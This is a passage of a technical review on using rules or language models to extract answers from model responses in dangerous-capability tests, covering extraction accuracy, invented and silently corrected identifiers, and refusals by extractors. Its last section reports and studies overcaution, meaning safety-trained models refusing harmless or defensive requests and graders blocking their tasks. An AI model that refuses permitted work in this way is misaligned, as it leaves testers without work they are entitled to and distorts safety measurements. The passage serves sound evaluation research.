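Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, measured the difference on text written by language models, which makes their test more relevant to capability testing than most. They fine-tuned 19 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to find the final answer in another model's response. They trained them on 26,900 samples, with responses from ten models to eight kinds of task. GPT-4 labelled the responses twice, using different prompts. People then relabelled all the mathematics questions and any other responses where the two labels differed.

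For the main test, people labelled 4,482 responses to eleven tasks that were not in the training data. The researchers compared their models with the regular expressions in widely used evaluation frameworks. *Extraction accuracy* is the share of responses in which the program correctly identified the answer given. *Judgement accuracy* is the share that it then correctly marked as right or wrong.

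| Extractor | Extraction accuracy | Judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.18% | 97.61% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.42% | 97.48% |
| OpenCompass, regular expressions | 74.38% | 88.70% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 69.57% | 84.20% |
| LM Eval Harness, regular expressions | 67.80% | 85.92% |

Judgement accuracy is higher than extraction accuracy because some extraction errors don't change the final mark. If a response is wrong and the extractor finds nothing in it, the grader still marks it wrong. A tester who checked only the final marks would therefore underestimate how often the extractor fails.

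OpenCompass handles only two of the four question types, lettered options and mathematics, so its average covers fewer questions. The smallest xFinder model still scored higher on both types, with 94.8% on lettered options and 92.3% on mathematics, compared with 77.5% and 68.1% for OpenCompass.

GPT-4 was far larger than any xFinder model, but with only a prompt it extracted fewer answers correctly than the best regular expressions did. The xFinder models' advantage in this experiment came from training on the task. These results are from 2024, and current models would probably do much better with a prompt alone.

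xFinder also had an easier job than an extractor for hazardous answers would have. It received the question, the type of answer to expect and the range of possible answers, so on a multiple-choice question it had to choose from a short list. It also had to find only one answer per response.

### When the yardstick is another model

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an even larger gap. They trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether a short answer matches a reference answer in subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. In one example, a rule-based verifier rejected 4.9 N·m as a match for 4.9 J, although the two units are equivalent.

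The researchers sampled 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted as correct. The rules, based on Math-Verify, accepted 22.2% of them, and the trained verifier accepted 78.7%. The rules did worst on lists and free strings. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify had accepted 47% of correct answers to general science questions, so the mix of answer types matters a great deal.

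Gemini is itself a language model and makes mistakes, so these percentages measure agreement with Gemini, which is not quite the same as recall. The trained verifier also had an advantage because it had learned from Gemini's verdicts and may have picked up some of Gemini's errors. The comparison doesn't measure precision, because the sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, and a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

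Ma and colleagues also used each verifier to train a copy of the same model for 120 steps. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the copy trained with the language-model verifier scored 60.1% and the one trained with rules scored 58.1%. On mathematics, they scored 50.4% and 50.0%, respectively. The rules' many wrong rejections did some harm, but much less than one might expect from the gap between 22.2% and 78.7%.

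### Tests on clinical and scientific prose

Other recent studies have run rules and models on the same documents, often looking for several items in each. Besides the heart reports, these include a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs by Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), *Who labels best?*, a test of small models in *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models* (2026), and a comparison on notes by three doctors in *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025).

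| Study | Task | Rules | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgado and colleagues | Measurements in 1,342 free-text heart reports | Precision 83.2%, recall 72.7% | Precision 87.2%, recall 88.5% (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) |
| Fink and colleagues | 14 fields in each of 2,923 template-based scan reports | F1 81% | F1 98% (Falcon3-10b and GPT-4.1-mini) |
| *Clinical Term Extraction* | Clinical terms | Precision 65.2%, recall 54.4%, F1 about 59% | F1 37.8% (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) |
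| *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy* | Drug names in three doctors' notes | Score 0.843 | Score 0.858 (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) |

The heart reports provide the best evidence that language models have higher recall. The reports came from 15 cardiologists who wrote in different ways, and the researchers had tailored their regular expressions to the usual structure and terms. Llama still detected about 290 more of the 1,820 measurements than the rules did, with slightly better precision. Overall accuracy shows little of this difference (96.7% for Llama and 94.3% for the rules) because 86.4% of the fields were empty, and a program that extracted nothing would have got all of those right.

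Some of the models' gain came from correcting typing errors. Where a report had ",93" or "089", the models returned 0.93 and 0.89, which counted as correct because the human annotators had made the same repairs. In a capability test, such repairs would silently correct the answers being tested. When the researchers added a step that discarded any value not present in the text, GPT-OSS's recall fell only from 88.4% to 87.9%, so corrections explain little of the models' lead.

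The scan reports came from a template with a fixed set of permitted values, which suits rules well. The rules failed on just 1.9% of the fields, mostly where a radiologist had added free text or edited an entry. Their F1 of 81% looks much worse, probably because the averaging gives extra weight to rare values. Eight radiologists who did the same task had a similar gap, with an accuracy of 99.5% and an F1 of 92%. The researchers also treated the rules' output as correct wherever it matched a permitted value, and had people review only the failures. In a random check of 400 accepted fields, the researchers found no errors.

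In the chemistry study, Baig and colleagues credit the language model with finding 46 chemical formulas where the regular expressions found none. However, they had written patterns for six fields, and the formula was not one of them, so the result doesn't show how many formulas a pattern could have found. Concentration is a fairer comparison because both methods tried to extract it. The patterns found a value in 35 of 71 recipes, and after the model had filled gaps, 41 of 68 had one. Part of that increase came from the model converting other units into molar concentrations, which a deterministic tool could do more safely.

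The extra findings from a language model may not be correct. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) compared patterns, language models and diagnostic codes on hospital discharge summaries. The patterns flagged acute kidney injury in 3.5% of notes, far fewer than the models or the codes did. But in a pooled sample of 6,500 notes, all three model variants flagged the condition in 103 notes that lacked the diagnostic code, and none flagged it in another 150 that had the code. Hospital codes contain errors too, so these disagreements don't show which method was right.

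### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

Rule-based parsers do much better when answers follow a fixed format. Yu and colleagues tested LM Eval Harness on two sets of responses. It extracted 81.1% of answers correctly on the set whose prompts requested a standard closing phrase, and 67.8% on the main test set, whose prompts did not. For mathematics, its accuracy was 75.0% with that request and 20.9% without it. The smallest xFinder model changed much less, from 96.9% to 93.4%. The two sets contained different tasks, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in economics, where many answers were multiple choice and the rules performed closer to the trained verifier.

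Standard vocabulary has a similar effect. In *Clinical Term Extraction*, a set of regular expressions comfortably beat every small language model on F1, apparently because clinicians write several of the target terms in nearly the same way each time. In medical concept linking, the task of matching phrases to codes in a clinical vocabulary, a dictionary-based system found more than frontier models did.

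This advantage depends on writers keeping to the expected terms. The study of three doctors' notes also measured how accurately each method identified skin lesions. Rules and Llama scored almost the same for two of the doctors, but for the third the rules scored 0.693 and Llama 0.876. The researchers warn that a single new term from a clinician can noticeably affect the rules' performance. The same problem can arise with a model under test, because its developers may change its style with every release.

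Rules also do well when a developer has tuned them closely to one source. In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, rules written for notes about patients' physical activity outperformed a Mistral model on two tasks, partly because the model often reported activity that wasn't there. The researchers caution that their rules may not transfer to other patients or clinics. Fine-tuned models can also do worse than rules when training examples are scarce. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* reports an average F-score of 94% for rules and 73% for a fine-tuned model on family history of cancer, which had few examples. The fine-tuned model did best on smoking and heart failure, which had plenty of examples.

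A model can also reach high recall by copying out too much text. *EPPCMinerBen* (2026) tested models on messages between patients and their doctors, asking them to quote the words that supported a label. Without examples, a model with 8 billion parameters tended to copy out large parts of the message, so its recall was 86.1% but its precision was 27.0%. A 3-billion-parameter model did the same, with a precision of only 8.6%. QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had higher precision (about 79%) but lower recall (about 55%). An extractor that returns most of a hazardous answer will miss very little, but someone will still have to read the answer.

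Rules can have an equally large gap between precision and recall. *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments* describes rules for finding people's reports of health improvements in informal online comments. Their precision was 97.6% and their estimated recall was 56.2%. The designers chose this balance deliberately because they wanted a clean collection of reports and could accept missing many. A dangerous-capability test could not accept missing that many hazardous answers.

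The work put into the prompt also matters. In a 2025 preprint, *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes*, rules identified a cancer treatment with an F1 of 85.7%. In the journal version, Llama 3.1 with a zero-shot prompt scored 88.9% on the same task. After the researchers analysed the model's errors and revised the prompt, it scored 100%. The scores of some other methods changed between the two versions, so the comparison with the rules is approximate. The improvement from 88.9% to 100% came from the prompt alone, and it took the same kind of work as improving a set of rules, which also involves reading the failures and writing down how to handle them.

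## Why do language models invent or correct identifiers?

A language model can link "bicarb" to baking soda because its training text used both terms in the same way. That text also contained many registry numbers, vulnerability numbers and structure strings. A language-model extractor can therefore write an identifier from its training instead of from the answer, and the output looks the same in either case.

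### Copying, supplying and changing

An extractor can fill in an identifier field in three ways. It may *copy* an identifier from the answer. It may *supply* one that the answer lacks, typically because the schema has a field for a registry number and the answer gives only a name. Or it may *change* the answer's identifier to a different one. The table shows what each could produce from an answer about caffeine, whose registry number is 58-08-2.

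| The answer gives | The extractor returns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine, 58-80-2 | 58-80-2 | Copied, slip included |
| Caffeine, no number | 58-08-2 | Supplied, and right |
| Caffeine, no number | 58-55-9 | Supplied, but this is theophylline, a related drug |
| Caffeine, no number | 58-07-2 | Supplied, but the check digit is wrong, so no substance has this number |
| Caffeine, 58-80-2 | 58-08-2 | Changed from wrong to right |
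| Caffeine monohydrate, 5743-12-4 | 58-08-2 | Changed from right to wrong |

Here 58-55-9 and 58-07-2 are invented identifiers. An extractor that supplies the right number credits the model under test with a number the model never gave, even though the correction looks harmless.

A pipeline may need a registry number for every compound, and looking it up in a registry is a sensible way to get it. But if a single field may hold either a number from the answer or one supplied by the extractor, the tester can't tell which it is without going back to the answer.

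### How a plausible string can name nothing

A language model working from its prompt alone has no list of valid registry numbers to consult. It writes a number token by token, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt, which includes the answer, and on patterns learned in training.

Suppose the answer gives caffeine's number as 58-80-2 instead of 58-08-2. After the extractor has written "58-", the answer makes "80" likely to come next, while training makes "08" likely because it usually follows in texts about caffeine. The extractor copies the mistake if the answer has the stronger influence and corrects it if training does. It doesn't need a separate step to detect the error before correcting it.

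When the answer contains no registry number, a model can supply one only from its training. It has seen enough registry numbers to reproduce their format and write digits that plausibly follow one another, but nothing checks whether the finished number exists. The check digit is particularly hard to get right this way, because a model that hasn't memorised the number would have to calculate a weighted sum of the other digits before writing it.

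Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent a model from inventing or correcting identifiers, because the most probable string can still be wrong. Constrained decoding can make invention more likely. If the schema requires a string of digits and doesn't allow a blank, the model has to write some digits even when the answer contains no identifier.

### How well models copy

Language models sometimes make mistakes even in simple copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested models on strings made from only two kinds of token, such as a long run of zeros and ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still made errors after the researchers fine-tuned it on such strings.

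Repetition is a likely cause. A model can copy by *prefix matching*, in which it finds the place in the source that matches the last few characters it wrote, then writes whatever comes next. This works if those characters occur only once. In a run of zeros and ones they occur in many places, so the model can continue from the wrong one.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) varied the amount of repetition in the source strings. It used strings of random letters, strings containing blocks of one letter, and strings of a single repeated letter, with 50 trials of each kind at each of five lengths from 30 to 3,000 characters. Qwen3.5 returned an empty output for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, 43 of the 250 strings with blocks, and none of the random strings. An empty output is easier to spot than a copy with one letter missing, which looks complete.

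A registry number has at most ten digits and little repetition, so copying one should be easy. Structure strings and biological sequences are riskier to copy. The SMILES string for stearic acid begins with 18 Cs in a row, and dropping one produces the string for a different acid. Neither study embedded its strings in prose, so neither provides an error rate for extraction. But they suggest that long, repetitive strings need an exact comparison with the source even when nothing prompts the extractor to change them.

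### Numbers copied into the wrong place

An extractor can copy a quantity exactly and still attach it to the wrong substance. In the kitchen experiment above, "a quarter of a cup" is the amount of vinegar, so an extractor that lists it as the amount of baking soda misreports the answer.

In *MeasHalu*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in measurements extracted from scientific articles. Some extractors fabricate a value. Others return a number that isn't a measurement, such as the 1 in "Fig. 1", or quote so much text that the field also contains the thing measured. Extractors may also attach a correct value to the wrong object or property. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen models to avoid these errors and compared them with larger models that were only prompted. The table gives F1 scores on the MeasEval benchmark, using the better of two prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini.

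| Model | Finding the quantity | Linking it to the thing measured | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 35.1% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 37.6% | 44.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 84.8% | 47.2% | 51.2% |

All three models were much better at finding quantities than at linking them to the right thing. F1 also falls when an extractor misses a value or quotes too many words, so these scores don't show how often GPT-5 made up a number. But they indicate that a tester who checks only that each number appears in the answer will pass many wrong records.

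*MeasHalu* also reports that earlier extraction systems tended to add chemical formulas that the text implied but never stated. This might be convenient for a chemist, but in a capability test the extractor may supply a formula that the model under test couldn't write.

### Supplying an identifier from memory

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) tested how well models supply identifiers without a document to read. They gave four models the name of a concept and asked for its identifier in a standard catalogue. For example, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 in the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do. The number can't be worked out from the name, so a model can only answer correctly from memory. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models in every catalogue.

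| Catalogue | Names tested | GPT-4 correct | Wrong answers that did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 (diseases) | 11,494 | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Uberon (anatomy) | 15,543 | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Wikidata (general) | 30,000 | 0.7% | 15.1% |

These models are now obsolete, so the kinds of error they made matter more than their accuracy figures. Between 70% and 92% of GPT-4's wrong answers were real identifiers that belonged to something else, so checking only that they existed in the catalogue would not have caught the errors. In the Gene Ontology, the wrong identifier often belonged to a concept with a similar name, as one would expect from a system that learns which strings appear near which words.

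GPT-4's recall of identifiers also depended on how often they appeared online with their names. Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the Web pages that contained both a name and its identifier, then sorted the concepts into 50 groups from the rarest pairs to the most common. The rank correlation between page count and accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. GPT-4's answers for common pairs changed less when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

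### Invented codes from recent models

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test with much newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models read hospital discharge summaries and gave each medical term its number in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. Doctors write only the terms in their notes, so the models had to supply the numbers. The dataset contains 272 summaries, 68 of them in the test set.

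The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival system, and they used its software to re-annotate the dataset. They acknowledge that this favours their product in the accuracy scores. The re-annotation has much less effect on the count of invented codes, because those can be identified by checking the official catalogue.

They tried four settings. In the first, the prompt listed the terms and the model only had to add codes. In the second, the model found the terms itself and gave the exact character position of each. In the third, it gave each term and its occurrence number, such as the third "chest" in the note. In the fourth, the model listed the terms, a search program retrieved the five catalogue entries with the most similar names, and the model chose among them. The ranges below cover the three models.

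| Setting | Codes that did not exist | Distinct codes that did not exist | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms given | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | – | – |
| Exact positions | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 1.6–58.8% | 2.2–9.5% |
| Occurrence numbers | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 68.5–72.3% | 31.8–55.3% |
| Retrieval | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 15.6–20.4% | 23.3–25.5% |

Invented codes make up a larger share of distinct codes than of all codes returned, because models repeat real codes and rarely repeat invented ones. Suppose an extractor returns 100 codes, of which 90 are repetitions of ten real codes and the other ten are all different and invented. Only 10% of the output is invented, but half of the distinct codes are. The first figure is more useful for estimating how many records are wrong, and the second for building a list of every compound mentioned.

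Recall with exact positions was very low mainly because language models are bad at counting characters and the scoring penalised a correct term at the wrong position. Medical knowledge had little to do with it. A tester who wants to know where an identifier came from should ask the model for the surrounding words and use software to find the position.

Most of the invented codes were malformed. SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit, which a simple calculation can verify, and in most settings it was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes. Random final digits would be wrong about 90% of the time. Other errors were harder to detect. Without retrieval, roughly 4% to 5% of the distinct codes had once been valid but were no longer in use, presumably because old and new codes appear together in the training text. GPT-5.2 sometimes ignored the instruction to use SNOMED CT and gave codes from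 LOINC, a catalogue of laboratory tests. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, it sometimes gave the right LOINC code and sometimes the code for a tumour's largest dimension.

The study counts a code as a hallucination only if it doesn't exist. In the setting that listed the terms, about 14% of Opus's codes did not exist, and its accuracy figures imply that another 41% existed but differed from the reference. For GPT-5.2, the shares were 14% and 56%. Some of those disagreements may reflect how the rival system annotated the data. Even so, the results fit the earlier finding that models give real identifiers for the wrong thing more often than nonexistent ones.

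Born and colleagues call it a paradox that models invented more codes when given the right terms, but the prompts may explain why. The prompt that listed the terms required exactly one code for each, with no "unknown" option. When a model found the terms itself, it could leave out a difficult one. The terms for which models invented the most codes were mainly short abbreviations for blood tests, and in that setting all of the worst 100 had a valid code in the reference data.

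Born and colleagues also found almost no link between how often a concept occurs in hospital notes and how often the models invented a code for it. This seems to contradict Bombieri and colleagues, but they counted Web pages that show the name and the identifier together, and a condition can be common in hospitals without its code appearing often online. Averaging over 50 groups also removes most of the scatter between individual concepts, which makes a correlation look stronger.

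### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes in the SNOMED CT study. GPT-5.2 invented none, and each Claude model invented one. Retrieval gives the model a list of codes to choose from, so it copies a code instead of supplying its own.

However, Opus's recall fell from 55.3% to 25.5% and its precision from 68.5% to 20.4%, compared with the setting that used occurrence numbers. The model can't choose the right entry if the search doesn't return it. Born and colleagues always retrieved five candidates and didn't try to tune the search, so accuracy might fall less with a better one.

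Exact matching may also overstate the errors. Opus scored 14.6% with retrieval and 9.0% without on another measure, which compares the characters that a system labels with each concept to those in the reference. Those scores rose to 45.4% and 27.3% with partial credit for closely related concepts. Many of the retrieved codes were apparently near misses, such as a general term in place of a specific one. These errors may be tolerable in a hospital database, but "a chloride" is a poor substitute for "sodium chloride" in a capability test.

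A simpler remedy for much of this in hazardous answers is a schema that asks for the registry number as written and allows a blank if the answer gives none. A separate program can then look up the name and store the result in another field.

### Disagreements that models miss

An answer may give both a name and a structure string, and the two may describe different molecules. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) examined how models handle such mismatches. Their benchmark, ChemIDBench, has a common name, a systematic name and a SMILES string for each of 896 approved drugs. They tested seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of them specially trained in chemistry. All seven are well behind today's frontier models, which may do better.

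The models could rarely name a drug from its structure. Given a SMILES string, the two chemistry models produced the drug's common name for 6.9% and 8.0% of molecules, and each of the five general models did so for less than 1%.

The researchers then paired the structure of one drug with the name of another. When they asked six of the models for the drug's common name, the models repeated the false name in 60.4% to 86.8% of cases and gave the name that matched the structure in at most 1.0%. When they asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring, the models mostly answered correctly for the structure. A model given one mismatched pair could therefore make statements about two different drugs. The result for names is weaker than it looks because the prompt presented the false name as a fact, which made repeating it the easiest response.

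A more direct test asked models whether a label correctly identified a structure. The five models for which Saadi and Wang give detailed results rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of wrong names taken from similar molecules. The model with the highest rate also rejected 34.5% of correct names, so its result partly reflects a greater tendency to reject any name. The larger chemistry model, ChemDFM-v2.0, was best at distinguishing right names from wrong ones. It accepted 93.6% of correct names and rejected 36.9% of wrong names from similar molecules, compared with 84.3% of those from molecules of a very different size. When choosing between the right name and a wrong one from a similar molecule, the models scored between 56.4% and 73.9%, where guessing would score 50%.

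A faithful extractor only has to return the name and the string separately, so that chemistry software can check whether they conflict. If the schema has a single field for "compound", these results suggest that the extractor would probably fill it with the name, and the grader would not see that the structure was wrong.

Models can also miss disagreements between a document and data extracted from it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a language model to check it against the sources. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows or columns. It also cited specific page numbers as the origin of two excerpts of unrelated text, so a page reference written by a model doesn't prove that a passage exists.

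### Reading the answer or solving the question

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic extractors with human readers. Eight small language models answered multiple-choice questions under four kinds of prompt. Four people then read 1,000 responses, 250 for each kind of prompt, and labeled each response with the option it gave or as having no valid answer.

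The researchers tested a set of 18 regular expressions and two of the xFinder models described above. They also tested a method that compares the probabilities the answering model assigns to each letter, without reading any response. The table shows agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa.

| Method | Free response | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
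| Regular expressions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| First-letter probabilities | 0.75 | – | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Two human readers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Rules and trained models did about equally well when responses had a fixed format. Both did worse when responses contained reasoning, while people still agreed with each other almost perfectly. These responses were limited to 512 tokens, and hazardous answers are usually longer, so the gap between extractors and human readers could be wider for hazardous answers.

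In most disagreements between xFinder and the readers, xFinder returned an answer where the readers had found no valid one. The readers rejected 58 of the 1,000 responses, 23 of them for conflicting answers. One response located most of the prehistoric carvings known as Venus figurines in Europe but gave Africa as its final answer.

Molfese and colleagues then built a harder test. They had another model rewrite 1,000 responses so that the final answer contradicted the reasoning, and write 1,000 more that argued for several options. People checked all 2,000. The larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of those arguing for several options. The smaller one flagged 0.6% and 0.9%, respectively.

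A capability test needs to record when a response contradicts itself, because someone following the instructions would have to decide which version to believe. A test that counts only final answers might accept "Africa" if the last line chooses it, since that is arguably what the response answered. But xFinder was trained to mark invalid responses, and it almost never did.

The last experiment tested whether xFinder sometimes answers the question itself. The researchers replaced the response with text that listed all the options and chose none. In one version, the text included a claim that a correct option existed and was easy to identify, then broke off. An extractor should report no answer, but the larger xFinder model chose an option in 58.9% of such cases on general-knowledge questions, and 68.2% of its choices were correct. On a set of school science questions, it chose an option in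 67.6% of cases, and 82.3% of its choices were correct. Random choices among four options would be correct about 25% of the time, so the extractor was using its own knowledge.

The smaller model failed differently. When the text gave "The correct option is" followed only by a list of all the options, it chose one in 96.9% of the general-knowledge cases, but only 23.1% of its choices were right, so it seems to have been guessing. The larger model chose an option in just 15.3% of these cases, and 74.8% of its choices were right. A more knowledgeable extractor may therefore make fewer of these errors, but they may be harder to notice because the chosen answers are usually right.

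xFinder can solve the problem because its input includes the question and the options. An extractor for hazardous answers may need the question to interpret a short reply, but it seldom needs the answer key, and leaving the key out removes one way for the right answer to reach the output.

### Corrections that nobody requested

Changing an identifier resembles a problem in speech recognition, where some systems have a language model repair a transcript without access to the recording. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) found that such models also damage transcripts that were already right. The usual overall error rate hides this because the repairs offset the damage, so the paper recommends reporting the damage separately as a *break-rate*. The same measure would suit extractors, where it would be the share of correct identifiers that come out wrong.

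Telling a model to leave correct text alone may not be enough. In a grammar-correction experiment in *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), corrections by three OpenAI models made the overall result worse, even though the prompt asked the models to avoid unnecessary changes. The models are old, and grammar correction requires changes in a way that extraction doesn't. But an instruction such as "copy exactly" only changes the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, so it can't guarantee an exact copy.

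No published study appears to have put known errors in registry numbers or similar identifiers into long answers and counted how many an extractor corrected. The evidence for silent correction is indirect and includes xFinder's tendency to solve questions and the models in the heart-report study that turned ",93" into 0.93. A tester could measure the rate fairly easily by swapping digits in harmless examples such as caffeine's registry number.

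### Why silent correction is the worse error

Invented identifiers are often easy to find. The number may fail its check digit, be missing from the registry, or belong to a substance that the answer never mentioned. A silent correction passes all three tests because the new number is the right one for the substance. For example, if an answer gives caffeine's number as 58-80-2 and the extractor changes it to 58-08-2, the new number has a valid check digit, appears in the registry and matches the name. A faithful copy would have failed the check-digit test. The change can be found only by comparing the extractor's output with the original answer.

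Silent corrections also inflate the score. Each turns a wrong answer into a right one, so they don't cancel out over a large test. They are probably most common for well-known substances, whose identifiers appear often in training text. Identifiers for obscure substances appear less often, so the extractor is more likely to invent them. It could therefore score a model too high on familiar chemicals and too low on rare ones.

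A stronger extractor could make the problem worse. If a tester switches to an extractor that has memorized more identifiers, the model under test may score higher on the same answers and so appear to have improved.

Overestimating danger in a safety test is often reasonable for a single release decision, but testers can only allow for an overestimate they can see. If the extractor already repairs most of a model's mistakes, the score will hardly change when a later model stops making them, even though the test should detect that improvement.

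### When the unusual answer is right

An extractor can also replace a correct but unusual answer with a familiar one. Caffeine monohydrate, a form of caffeine that contains water, has its own registry number, 5743-12-4. The number 58-08-2 appears far more often in text about caffeine, so a model may write that instead. Both numbers are real and have valid check digits, but only 5743-12-4 fits an answer about the monohydrate.

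The same can happen with quantities. Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver, which is some 1,600 metres above sea level. If an answer about cooking there gives 95 °C, the extractor may replace it with 100 °C, the textbook value for sea level. The grader then marks a correct answer wrong because the extractor didn't account for altitude.

Retired codes create a similar risk. When a catalogue replaces an identifier, the old one may remain more common in training text for years, so an extractor could replace a current identifier with an outdated one. These errors would mostly affect models whose answers are more specific or more current than the extractor's training data, and those may be the models that testers most need to measure accurately.

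## What happens when a safety-trained extractor refuses?

A language-model extractor may refuse to process an answer. Developers train most general-purpose models to turn down dangerous requests, and an extractor in a capability test has to read some of the most dangerous text that another model can produce. It is therefore likely to refuse the answers that matter most. Depending on how the pipeline handles these refusals, the model under test can look much less capable than it is.

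### Why a model declines defensive work

Developers often teach refusal by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model also learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests, which they call *refusal triggers*. One example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training also links refusal to "create a video" and "Can you help me".

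To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts of the training requests and keep the rest. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71.4%. The more closely a harmless request resembled the harmful training examples, the more often the model refused it.

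Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied the same problem during training. As training continued, models refused more harmful prompts, but also more harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of the harmful prompts and over 20% of the harmless lookalikes.

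Their explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the model's response to similar ones. When the model learns to refuse a harmful prompt *x*, its probability of refusing another prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to *K(x′, x)*, which measures how similarly training on each prompt changes the model's parameters. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, and ordinary training hardly changed it.

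These experiments used small open models and simple safety training, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial models, though the mechanism probably does, at least in part. An extraction prompt consists of a short, harmless instruction and a long answer that may contain many refusal triggers.

The comparison with over-refusal is limited because that research covers harmless requests, whereas the text in a capability test may be dangerous. A list of its key details could be more useful to an attacker than the original text. The extractor also can't verify who is running it, so the developer may have intended it to refuse even when this frustrates a tester.

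Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 exchanges from a cybersecurity competition in which student teams defended computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, including 34.3% of those about analysing malware but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others.

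A classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while one that used only attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. This fits the idea that models respond to a general resemblance to harmful requests rather than only to individual words. A tester therefore can't reliably predict an extractor's refusals from a list of alarming words.

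### How often graders refuse

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) needed a language model to grade other models' responses to safe and unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages. They tried three recent models as judges and recorded how many judgements failed or were blocked.

| Judge | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Safe, English | Safe, African languages |
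|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.85% | 70.83% | 3.43% | 10.81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.16% | 36.27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers retried each blocked judgement up to three times, so temporary technical faults should account for little of this. They stopped the Claude run early to save money and chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their judge. The task was grading, with prompts on subjects such as fraud, hate speech and violence, so the rates for extracting chemical names could be quite different. But the gap between judges is very large, and none of the three was old or weak.

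The spread is similar in biology. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design, and outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Answering these questions is a more sensitive task than copying details from an existing answer. No published study appears to report how often extractors refuse hazardous chemical or biological answers, so a tester has to measure this for the chosen model and provider.

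### Four forms of refusal

Suppose an answer says that a tablet contains 200 mg of caffeine. An extractor could refuse to process it in four ways.

| Form | What the pipeline receives | What the pipeline notices |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A sentence declining the task | An error, because the sentence isn't valid JSON |
| Provider's block | A status code and little or no text | A refusal, if the software reads the code |
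| Empty or malformed field | `null`, or broken JSON | Broken JSON as an error, but `null` as "not in the answer" |
| Sanitised extraction | "A stimulant, at a typical dose" | Nothing |

An open refusal is the easiest kind to find, although a pipeline may record it as an ordinary formatting error. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how consistently language models judge text, records refusals flagged by the provider separately from output that its software can't parse. The distinction matters because a tester can fix a formatting error by improving the prompt or the parser, whereas a refusal may mean that the model is unsuitable.

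A provider's block may come from a filter outside the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of outright refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They attribute these refusals more to how they accessed the models than to the models' reasoning about each case. A tester should therefore record the provider and the type of access along with the model's name.

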